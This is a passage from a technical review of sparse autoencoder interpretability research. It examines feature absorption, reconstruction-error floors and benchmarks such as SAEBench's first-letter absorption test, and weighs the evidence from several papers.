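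In a second experiment, Cui and colleagues divided the latents into k groups and kept the largest in each to make TopK faster. Reweighting raised the scores of the last three layers by 1.9 to 2.7 points. But the ordinary SAE scored 7 to 16 points lower in those layers with this grouped rule than with standard TopK. If the researchers scored both experiments in the same way, the choice of activation rule affected the scores several times as much as reweighting did.

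The scoring method isn't entirely clear. The main text defines the score as the accuracy of predictions about which samples activate a latent. The appendix describes a different procedure, in which GPT-4 writes the description, GPT-3.5 predicts the activation on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

The definition of the weights also changes. In the theory and the synthetic experiment, each activation dimension has a weight based on its own variance. For Pythia, the paper bases the weights on the variance of the SAE's latents but still applies them to the activation dimensions. There are 32 latents per dimension and no obvious way to match latents to dimensions, so it is unclear exactly which method produced the gains.

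Cui and colleagues also report higher scores on the larger language model Llama-3-8B and on ResNet-18, an image classifier. They trained the ResNet with a method that makes some of its dimensions monosemantic, then trained SAEs with 16,384 latents and k = 16 on its output. They measured semantic consistency, the share of a latent's most strongly activating images that belong to the same class. Reweighting improved consistency for every α they tried, up to 2.5.

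In the main version of this experiment, each dimension's weight was its semantic consistency. The training loss therefore put more weight on reconstructing the dimensions that track image classes, and the researchers then tested whether the SAE's latents track image classes. We would expect an improvement on this test whether or not the latents come closer to the network's true features. Weighting by variance also gave an improvement, which is better evidence because variance does not depend on the class labels.

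None of these experiments measured whether activations became stronger or more accurate. The results could come from an SAE that still shrinks its features but uses more latents for features that are easy to describe.

### The floor in the scaling law

If missing features caused all the remaining error, adding latents should eventually remove it. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* fits a formula to the errors of TopK SAEs trained to convergence on GPT-4's activations. For n latents, of which k are active, the share of the variance left unexplained is

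L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k log k + β_n log n + γ log k log n) + exp(ζ + η log k).

(The Greek letters here are fitted constants, unrelated to the α and γ above.) The first term shrinks as the SAE gets wider. The second does not contain n, so it would remain however many latents the SAE had. With the published constants, the two terms come to:

| Active latents | Floor | Rest of the error, 131,072 latents | Rest of the error, 16 million latents |
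|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 128 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

The floor would make up about three quarters of the error at the largest size with 128 active latents. The last column is an extrapolation, because the researchers could not afford to train their 16-million-latent SAE to convergence.

The researchers added an error floor to the formula because it then fitted the data much better. They had not expected a floor, because an SAE with enough latents could, though useless, have a separate latent for every activation that ever occurs and reconstruct each one with zero error using only that latent.

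They attribute this to activations containing components with different amounts of structure, perhaps including some noise. When they trained SAEs on random Gaussian data with 768 dimensions, the error fell only as n^−0.04, compared with about n^−0.26 on the activations of GPT-2 Small. Doubling the number of latents therefore reduces the error by 3% on noise and by 16% on real activations. Over the range of sizes that anyone can train, a component whose error falls by 3% per doubling is hard to distinguish from one whose error never falls.

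This floor is a reconstruction error, so it can never be negative. The part of the error that Cui and colleagues say training cannot remove is a different quantity, the reconstruction loss minus the recovery loss, which is negative in the opposite-pair example.

The theory also gives no reason to expect such a floor, because it assumes that activations are exact sums of feature directions, which a wide enough SAE can reconstruct perfectly. If the floor is real, it points to something the theory leaves out, such as noise, or to tokens with more features than the k latents can represent. The floor falls as k rises, which fits the second explanation.

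### What the remaining error consists of

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) collected the reconstruction error of publicly available JumpReLU and TopK SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B on about 247,000 tokens. They then tested how much of this error a linear function of the SAE's input activation could predict.

Between 15% and 72% of the error vector's variance was predictable, depending on the SAE. This share fell as SAEs became wider or had more active latents. Engels and colleagues call the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error. They interpret the linear part as evidence that SAEs miss large linear subspaces of the activation.

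Some of this predictability is unavoidable. If an SAE leaves 30% of the variance unexplained and its reconstructions have the best possible length, the error's average inner product with the activation equals the error's average squared length. Multiplying the activation by 0.3 therefore predicts 30% of the error, whatever features the SAE has missed. In general, the predictable share is at least the unexplained share. This would also make the predictable share fall as SAEs improve, as it did.

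Shrinkage is another possible source of linear error. If an SAE's reconstructions were perfect except for being 10% too short, the error would be one tenth of the activation and therefore entirely predictable from it. Engels and colleagues report that reversing shrinkage does not account for most of their result, which is plausible because neither type of SAE in their study has an L1 penalty.

In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the nonlinear part of the error stayed roughly constant as the number of latents increased, provided that the number of active latents stayed the same. Only the linear part shrank. If this continues, wider SAEs will learn the remaining features but still leave the nonlinear error. Like the fitted floor, this is an extrapolation from existing SAE sizes. The researchers' fit also leaves some linear error at any width.

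The tokens that a small SAE reconstructed badly were mostly the same ones that a larger SAE reconstructed badly, so the larger SAE's extra latents had not fixed the hardest cases.

Engels and colleagues used the length of the error to test whether nonlinear error consists of features that the SAE has yet to learn. If the missing features are nearly perpendicular and each has a typical strength, each one present adds a roughly fixed amount to the squared length of their sum. A linear function of the activation can then compute the squared length. In most layers, such a function predicted about 80% to 95% of the variance in the squared length of the total error. It did worse on the nonlinear part alone, which suggests that this part contains fewer unlearned features.

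A new SAE trained on the nonlinear error had a higher reconstruction loss and less interpretable latents than one trained on the linear error. Nonlinear error also harms the model's predictions, since each kind of error raised cross-entropy roughly in proportion to its size.

Replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit improved the reconstruction but reduced the nonlinear error only slightly, so the amortization gap explains little of that error, at least for the decoders that these SAEs had learned. Predicting the activation partly from the outputs of SAEs in earlier layers reduced the nonlinear error more. Some of the error that looks unstructured in one layer must therefore be related to features that SAEs can find in another.

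### Features that are not single directions

The theory assumes that each feature is one direction with a varying strength, and features that don't fit this assumption could also cause the remaining error. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work that found circular representations in the language models Mistral and Llama, where position on the circle encodes the information. Other researchers found that some features in small recurrent networks do not lie in any linear subspace.

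Suppose, for example, that a feature always has length 1 but can point in any direction in a plane, and that an SAE covers it with eight evenly spaced latents, one of which is active at a time. When the feature points halfway between two latents, the active latent is 22.5 degrees away from it and has an activation of 0.92. A researcher who took each latent for a separate feature might call this shrinkage, but 0.92 gives the lowest reconstruction error possible with that latent's direction.

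With eight latents, the squared error averaged over the circle is 5% of the squared length. With 16 it is 1.3%, so each doubling divides the error by about four. Representing a circle therefore takes extra latents but does not impose a minimum error. It also produces a kind of splitting, because eight latents together encode what the model represents as one quantity.

The error falls much more slowly for features that vary in many ways. If a feature's direction can vary in q independent ways, the error with one active latent falls roughly as n^(−2/q), where n is the number of latents. For a circle, q is 1. At q = 20, doubling the number of latents removes only about 7% of the error, and at q = 50 it removes about 3%, the same rate as in the experiment with Gaussian noise. An SAE's scaling curve alone is therefore not enough to distinguish noise from a structured feature with many dimensions.

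## Absorption measured in trained models

Researchers cannot detect absorption from reconstruction error, so they need another way to know when a latent should have fired. Chanin and colleagues used first-letter spelling because the first letter of every token in a model's vocabulary is easy to check, language models can usually name it, and each letter is a parent feature with many possible children.

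### The first-letter test

The main experiments use the language model Gemma-2-2B. Each prompt gives several words with their first letters, then one more word whose first letter the model must give. The researchers recorded the activation at that last word from the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to. They trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words and tested the probes on the rest. If a probe correctly identifies a word as starting with S, the activation contains that information, so a faithful SAE should have a latent that fires on the word.

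The probe's direction is also an estimate of the parent feature's direction. For each letter, the researchers picked the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. Usually one or two latents were clearly more similar than the rest, and a second selection method gave nearly the same results.

Most of the SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. The researchers also trained L1 SAEs on the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK SAEs on Llama. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested.

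No SAE's letter latents classified words as well as the probes did. When L0, the average number of latents active per token, was low, the letter latents had high precision (they fired mostly on the right words) but low recall (they missed many of those words). When L0 was high, the pattern reversed. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. The best L0 also varied by letter, and for Z, which is rare, it was the lowest available.

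### The latent that misses "short"

Low recall could result from vanishing as well as absorption. To distinguish them, Chanin and colleagues examined an SAE at layer 3 with 16,000 latents, about 59 of them active per token. Its latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S and has an F1 score of 0.81. It does not activate on "short", but latent 1085 does, and that latent responds to variants of the word, such as "short" and "SHORT".

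Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

The two-feature theory can reproduce a similarity this low if the child is much stronger than the parent. If the two directions are perpendicular, a similarity of 0.12 means that the part specific to "short" is about 8.3 times as long as the part for S. Adding the S direction to the child latent then raises its activation by less than 1%. Absorption would avoid 94% of the L1 penalty that a separate parent latent would add, compared with 59% when parent and child are equally strong.

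To test whether the model uses this small component, the researchers ablated latents one at a time, setting each to zero, and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the other letters. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back in so that inserting the SAE would not itself change the model's output. On "short", ablating latent 1085 had an effect of more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5.

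They then removed the S direction from latent 1085's contribution and repeated the ablation. The latent's effect almost disappeared, so the S component was responsible for it. The model therefore uses the S direction to spell "short", and the SAE includes that direction in a latent that appears to be only about the word. This counts against treating the absorbing code as an equally good description of the network.

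Absorption may also explain why editing first-letter latents doesn't reliably change the letter a model gives. Chanin and colleagues turned off the latent for a word's true first letter and set another letter's latent to its usual strength. In layers 7 to 9, edits using the best SAEs often had a substantial average effect, but the model's answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others.

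### The absorption rate

To count such cases automatically, the researchers first allow for feature splitting, since a letter may have separate latents for its capital and lower-case forms. They add latents to a small probe one at a time and keep each addition that raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. These are the letter's main latents. A word counts as a case of absorption if

- the probe on the full activation correctly identifies the letter,
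- all the main latents are zero,
- the latent with the largest ablation effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and
- its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's.

The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words that the probe correctly assigns to the letter. If more than 200 words for a letter pass the first two tests, the researchers estimate the count from a sample of 200.

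The similarity threshold of 0.025 is weak by itself, because about one random direction in nine would exceed it in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations. Excluding unrelated latents therefore depends mainly on the ablation test. The exact value of that test's threshold, 1.0, matters less, since the researchers judged that anything from 0.5 to 3.0 would work about as well.

The rate probably underestimates absorption because it leaves out words where the main latent fires weakly and words where several latents share the letter direction. It also can't measure absorption after layer 17. By then the model has copied the letter from the word to the position where it will answer, so ablations at the word have little effect.

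Across Gemma Scope, the absorption rate was higher in wider SAEs and in SAEs with fewer active latents (lower L0), and it showed no clear pattern by layer. The L0 result agrees with the set-based study described earlier.

The absorption rate counts only missed words, so even a poor latent can have a low rate. For example, a latent that fires on every token has a rate of zero. The letter latents lost precision at high L0, so part of the fall in absorption may come from latents that fire too readily.

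### SAEBench's absorption score

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) made the first-letter test one of eight measures in a standard benchmark. It replaced ablation with a calculation that works in every layer and needs no further runs of the language model. If p is the probe's direction, a latent with activation a_i and unit decoder direction d_i contributes a_i(d_i · p) to the probe's score for the letter.

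For each word that the probe classifies correctly, the benchmark compares the main latents' total contribution, M, with the amount of the letter direction in the original activation. If M is smaller, it adds up the positive contributions of other latents to get A, and the word's absorption score is

A / (A + M).

All other words score zero, and the SAE's score is the average over all the words that the probe classifies correctly. If the main latents contribute 0.4 and the others 0.6, the word scores 0.6, so the score includes partial absorption and absorption by several latents together. Chanin and colleagues reported the fraction for this reason in their study of hedging.

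The default settings can inflate the absorption score. The formula allows minimum values for a latent's similarity to the probe and for the total contribution of the absorbing latents, but the published settings effectively turn both off. Any latent with a positive contribution therefore counts, even if its similarity to the letter direction is accidental. For example, if a main latent has a similarity of 0.6 with the probe and 40 unrelated latents with random directions are equally active, the positive contributions of those 40 would average about 0.33 in total in 2,304 dimensions. If the main latent falls even slightly short, the word then scores 0.33/(0.33 + 0.60), or about 0.36, without any absorption. This background makes the absolute values hard to interpret, but it cannot explain why measured absorption falls as L0 rises, because it grows with the number of active latents.

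The scores also vary widely. For SAEs on four layers of Gemma-2-2B, *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports average scores between 24.4 and 36.3, each with a range of about ±20. At layer 10, the SAE scored 36.3 ± 20.2 and a skip transcoder, which predicts a layer's output instead of reconstructing its input, scored 28.6 ± 13.3. If the ± values are standard deviations across 26 letters, the two scores differ by about 1.6 standard errors.

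Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven types and compared them at three widths. Absorption increased from 4,000 to 65,000 latents for every type, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries. Better reconstruction did not guarantee less absorption. For example, Gated SAEs reconstructed better than SAEs trained with p-annealing, a variant of the sparsity penalty, but consistently absorbed more.

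The benchmark can test only parent features that researchers can label and a probe can find. The 26 letters cover a tiny fraction of an SAE's latents, and researchers have no equivalent of a spelling dictionary for labeling a concept such as deception. The language model must also represent the concept well. Results for the smaller Pythia-160M followed substantially different patterns, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to the model's weaker knowledge of the tested concepts. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from letters to concept families on GPT-2, but its test still relies on known concepts.

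### Looking for absorption without labels

Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for latents whose encoder and decoder directions differ, because absorption produces this difference in toy models. When the parent and child features have equal strength, both latents have an encoder–decoder similarity of 0.71, compared with 1 for faithful latents.

The "short" example suggests that this method would miss many absorbing latents. If latent 1085's encoder points only along the word's own direction and its decoder has a component of 0.12 along S, their similarity is still 0.993. The parent latent may be easier to detect because its encoder has to subtract a small amount of the direction for each word on which it fails to fire. By the same calculation, 50 such words with perpendicular directions would reduce its similarity to about 0.76. But an encoder may also differ from its decoder to avoid interference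 from overlapping features, so a low similarity doesn't prove absorption.

Another approach is to train a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. Chanin and colleagues cite earlier work in which such a "meta-SAE" divided a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". "Starts with E" is the kind of parent feature that a word latent might absorb. This method doesn't require naming the parent feature in advance, but someone still has to interpret the parts and check whether the parent latent was inactive.

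A third approach looks for parent and child latents directly. Earlier studies treated one latent as another's parent if it fires nearly every time the other does. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) calls this test activation coverage. The test finds many false pairs. One latent, which had no clear meaning and fired on 20% of tokens, appeared to be the parent of many unrelated latents. Another, for time expressions such as "today" and "morning", appeared to be the parent of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it fired weakly on those words.

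Coverage also fails on the pairs where absorption occurs. A fully absorbed parent never fires with its child, so its coverage of that child is zero.

Cao and colleagues add a second test, the reconstruction condition. They train a probe to predict when the child latent fires, then check whether the decoder directions of the parent and child latents are both similar to the probe's direction. The probe's labels come from the SAE's own activations, so nobody has to name the concept. A pair that passes this test but fails the coverage test could be a case of absorption. They use the two tests only to find hierarchies, however. A search for absorption could go wrong in cases like one of their examples, where the probe for a "Monday" latent was more similar to a latent for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" than to the parent latent for time expressions.

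### Changing the training objective

If the sparsity objective causes absorption, an objective that makes absorption costly should reduce it.

Matryoshka SAEs, designed by Bussmann and colleagues, divide their latents into nested groups, from a small group up to the full set, and train each group to reconstruct the activation on its own. Suppose the smallest group contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent. In a faithful SAE, the smallest group reconstructs the S part of "short" and leaves a squared error of 1. If absorption keeps the parent latent inactive, the group reconstructs nothing and the error is 2. Absorption still saves one active latent, which reduces an L0 penalty by λ, so it lowers the total loss only if λ is above 1. When parent and child are in the same group, absorption doesn't add this extra error.

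On SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs had the best absorption scores at the usual L0 of 40 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues reported that hierarchical designs did 30% to 40% better on this and one other measure. But Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with the same number of active latents. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than other types.

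The small groups can also cause hedging. Consider the earlier hierarchy in which the parent occurs alone on 20% of inputs and with its child on 5%. An SAE with a single latent tilts that latent 13 degrees towards the child. Now add a second latent for the child in an outer group and give both groups equal weight in the loss. The outer group's error partly counteracts the tilt, and the best angle satisfies

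tan 2θ = p₂/p₁,

where p₁ and p₂ are again the probabilities of the parent alone and of both together. This gives 7 degrees. Nesting therefore prevents absorption in this example but leaves about half of the hedging.

*HiPACE* also predicts that the SAE can discard detail about individual children. If the smallest group already contains the exact parent direction, an outer latent for what distinguishes one child adds λ to the loss and removes an error of α², so the SAE drops this detail once λ exceeds α². For three active children with α² = 0.25, that threshold is 0.25, compared with 0.375 for an ordinary SAE. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction needs an extra assumption to ensure that the smallest group learns the parent direction exactly, an assumption that hedging violates.

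OrtSAE uses an orthogonality penalty to discourage latents from having similar decoder directions. In the two-feature example, the absorbing child latent has a similarity of 0.71 with the parent latent, so the penalty raises the loss when absorption occurs. Real absorbing latents may have a much lower similarity. Latent 1085's similarity to the S probe is only 0.12, so the penalty would need to act on small overlaps too. A strong penalty on small overlaps could also separate directions that really overlap in the model. Prieto and colleagues' word-list experiments suggest that the directions of related features may overlap in this way.

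Matching-pursuit SAEs instead encourage orthogonality by choosing one latent at a time, subtracting its contribution and choosing the next to fit what remains. In Cao and colleagues' tests, these SAEs showed more absorption than TopK SAEs despite reconstructing activations better. The selection rule may explain this. If the dictionary contains a latent that points along the whole activation for "short", the SAE chooses it first, and nothing remains for the "starts with S" latent to reconstruct.

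Tree SAEs assign each child latent to a parent and set the child to zero whenever the parent is zero. The SAE then cannot represent "short" with the child latent alone, so absorption no longer reduces the number of active latents. Each level of the tree, together with the levels before it, must also reconstruct the activation, which discourages the parent latent from firing only weakly. Absorption can still occur between a parent and child that the tree does not link.

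Cao and colleagues compared the designs on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, using 24,576 latents and an L0 of roughly 32 to 80.

| Design | Absorption | Reconstruction | Other drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Lower than TopK | Worse than Tree SAE | Hedging expected in the inner groups |
| Tree SAE | Similar to Matryoshka | Better than TopK and Matryoshka | More dead latents |
| Matching pursuit | Higher than TopK | Best | Less interpretable latents |

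Latents die in Tree SAEs because a child under an inactive parent never fires and so cannot improve. To reduce this, Cao and colleagues regularly move dead children to parents that are often active or reconstruct poorly. In one four-level SAE, almost no latents were dead at any level with this step, compared with 8% at one level without it. Halfway through training, they also release any remaining dead latents from their parents, which lets those latents fire without an active parent but removes the protection against absorption. They still list a high number of dead latents as a limitation.

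Tree SAEs also had more parent–child pairs that passed both of Cao and colleagues' tests. This comparison favours Tree SAEs because their gating rule guarantees activation coverage for every pair in the tree. The similar absorption scores of Tree and Matryoshka SAEs are more informative because they come from the separate first-letter test.

### HiPACE on Pythia-160M

In *HiPACE*, Zhang and colleagues tried to test their threshold for parent coding on word families from WordNet, a database that groups English words into categories and subcategories. They used a public TopK SAE for Pythia-160M with 32,768 latents, 32 of them active per token.

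They preregistered a test, fixing the measure and the criterion for success before measuring anything. For each of 50 families with 4 to 10 child words, they recorded the most active latent on each word. Their measure of absorption was the share of samples on which the family's most common top latent was the most active. The theory predicts less parent coding in families with a higher threshold, so they required a correlation of −0.6 or lower between the estimated threshold and this share. At layer 6, the correlation was +0.41.

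They attribute the failure to family size. In a family of K children, a latent can come first on one word in K by chance, so small families tend to have higher shares. The estimated threshold, α²K/(K − 1), is also higher in small families, because Zhang and colleagues used family size in place of the number of active children. Both quantities therefore fall as K grows, which produces a positive correlation. It is unclear whether this also explains the correlations in a later replication, which were +0.12 on Pythia-160M and +0.49 on Pythia-410M. The replication paper reports both that controlling for K changed these values by at most 0.05 and that it eliminated the signal, which is contradictory for the +0.49 correlation.

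Zhang and colleagues then developed a new measure on the 50 families. For each family, they estimated a parent direction and a direction for each child from the model's activations, and scored how closely the SAE's decoder directions matched each one. The measure is the parent's score minus the average of the children's scores. They chose a different parent direction for each of the two main layers, fixed the procedure, and then applied it to 80 held-out families. Of these, 75 passed the filters at layer 6 and 41 at layer 11.

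| Layer | Parent direction | Correlation, original families | Correlation, holdout families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Average of the family | −0.681 | −0.605 |
| 11 | First principal component after subtracting the average | −0.933 | −0.914 |

These correlations control for family size. The researchers also replaced the true children with words from other families 500 times. None of these random groupings gave a correlation as strong as the real one in either layer, so the p-value is 0.002, the minimum possible with 500 replacements. The result replicates on new families and depends on real word groupings, which makes it better evidence than a correlation found after searching through measures on a single set of families.

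The correlation is much weaker evidence that SAEs switch from child coding to parent coding at a particular sparsity penalty. Once family size is held constant, the estimated threshold for this switch depends only on α², which measures how much the children differ. The correlation therefore shows that the parent–child gap is smaller in families whose children differ more, and any smooth relationship between the two could produce it without a switch. The random groupings test whether the families matter, but not whether sparsity does. A direct test would be to train SAEs with different values of k on the same activations and check whether each family switches at the predicted point.

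The stronger correlation, at layer 11, also relies on a measure that excludes the parent direction under the theory's model. In that model, every child activation contains the parent direction in full, so subtracting the family's average removes it. The first principal component of what remains is therefore perpendicular to the parent and shows how siblings differ. The layer 6 measure is closer to the theory because it uses the average itself, although the average also includes some of what is specific to each child.

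Two follow-up experiments have similar limits. Zhang and colleagues combined the activations of one to four children and found that the parent direction became more active as the number grew, with a correlation of 0.963 at layer 6. We would expect almost any SAE that reads the parent direction to show this, because each added child contributes more of that direction. In the second experiment, they added family directions to the model's activations. Adding the parent direction raised the model's relative score for the correct category by 0.0523, reversing it lowered the score by 0.0474, and random directions had almost no effect. But adding a child direction also raised the score by 0.0523, so the experiment does not distinguish parent from child. Zhang and colleagues limit their causal claim to the family as a whole.

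They also rule out hedging because the encoder and decoder directions of the most active latents had a median similarity of 0.94. But high similarity doesn't rule out hedging, since hedging can tilt both directions by the same amount. In an SAE with tied weights, the similarity is exactly 1 even for a hedged latent.

### What the tests can show about cause

The ablation experiment shows that latent 1085's S component affects how the model spells "short", but it does not show why training put the component there.

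The trends across Gemma Scope are consistent with the sparsity explanation, but width, sparsity and training data often vary together in public collections of SAEs. A wider SAE may absorb more because it has room for more word latents, was trained too little for its size, or has a different L0.

SAEBench rules out some of these alternatives. Karvonen and colleagues trained all their own SAEs on the same 500 million tokens in the same order and varied width and target L0 separately, and absorption still increased with width. But with the amount of text fixed, each latent in a wider SAE has fewer examples to learn from. SAEs with a sparsity penalty also don't hit their target L0 exactly, and the published width comparison averages over L0 values from 40 to 200.

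The comparison between Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs gives stronger evidence about the objective. The benchmark's Matryoshka SAEs use the same activation rule and training data as its BatchTopK SAEs, but their loss also requires smaller groups of latents to reconstruct the activation. The Matryoshka SAEs showed less absorption, as the theory predicts. However, the nested loss also changes which features the SAE learns first and how general they are, so the experiment can't show how much of the reduction comes from the penalty on silent parents.

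Changing how often features occur would test the sparsity explanation more directly. In the two-feature theory, absorption reduces the sparsity penalty in proportion to how often parent and child occur together. Researchers could train several SAEs of the same width and L0 on one language model's activations, changing only how often the word "short" appears in the text. If the reduced penalty drives absorption, the "starts with S" latent should skip "short" more often as the word becomes more common. If frequency makes no difference, something else would have to explain which words the latent skips.
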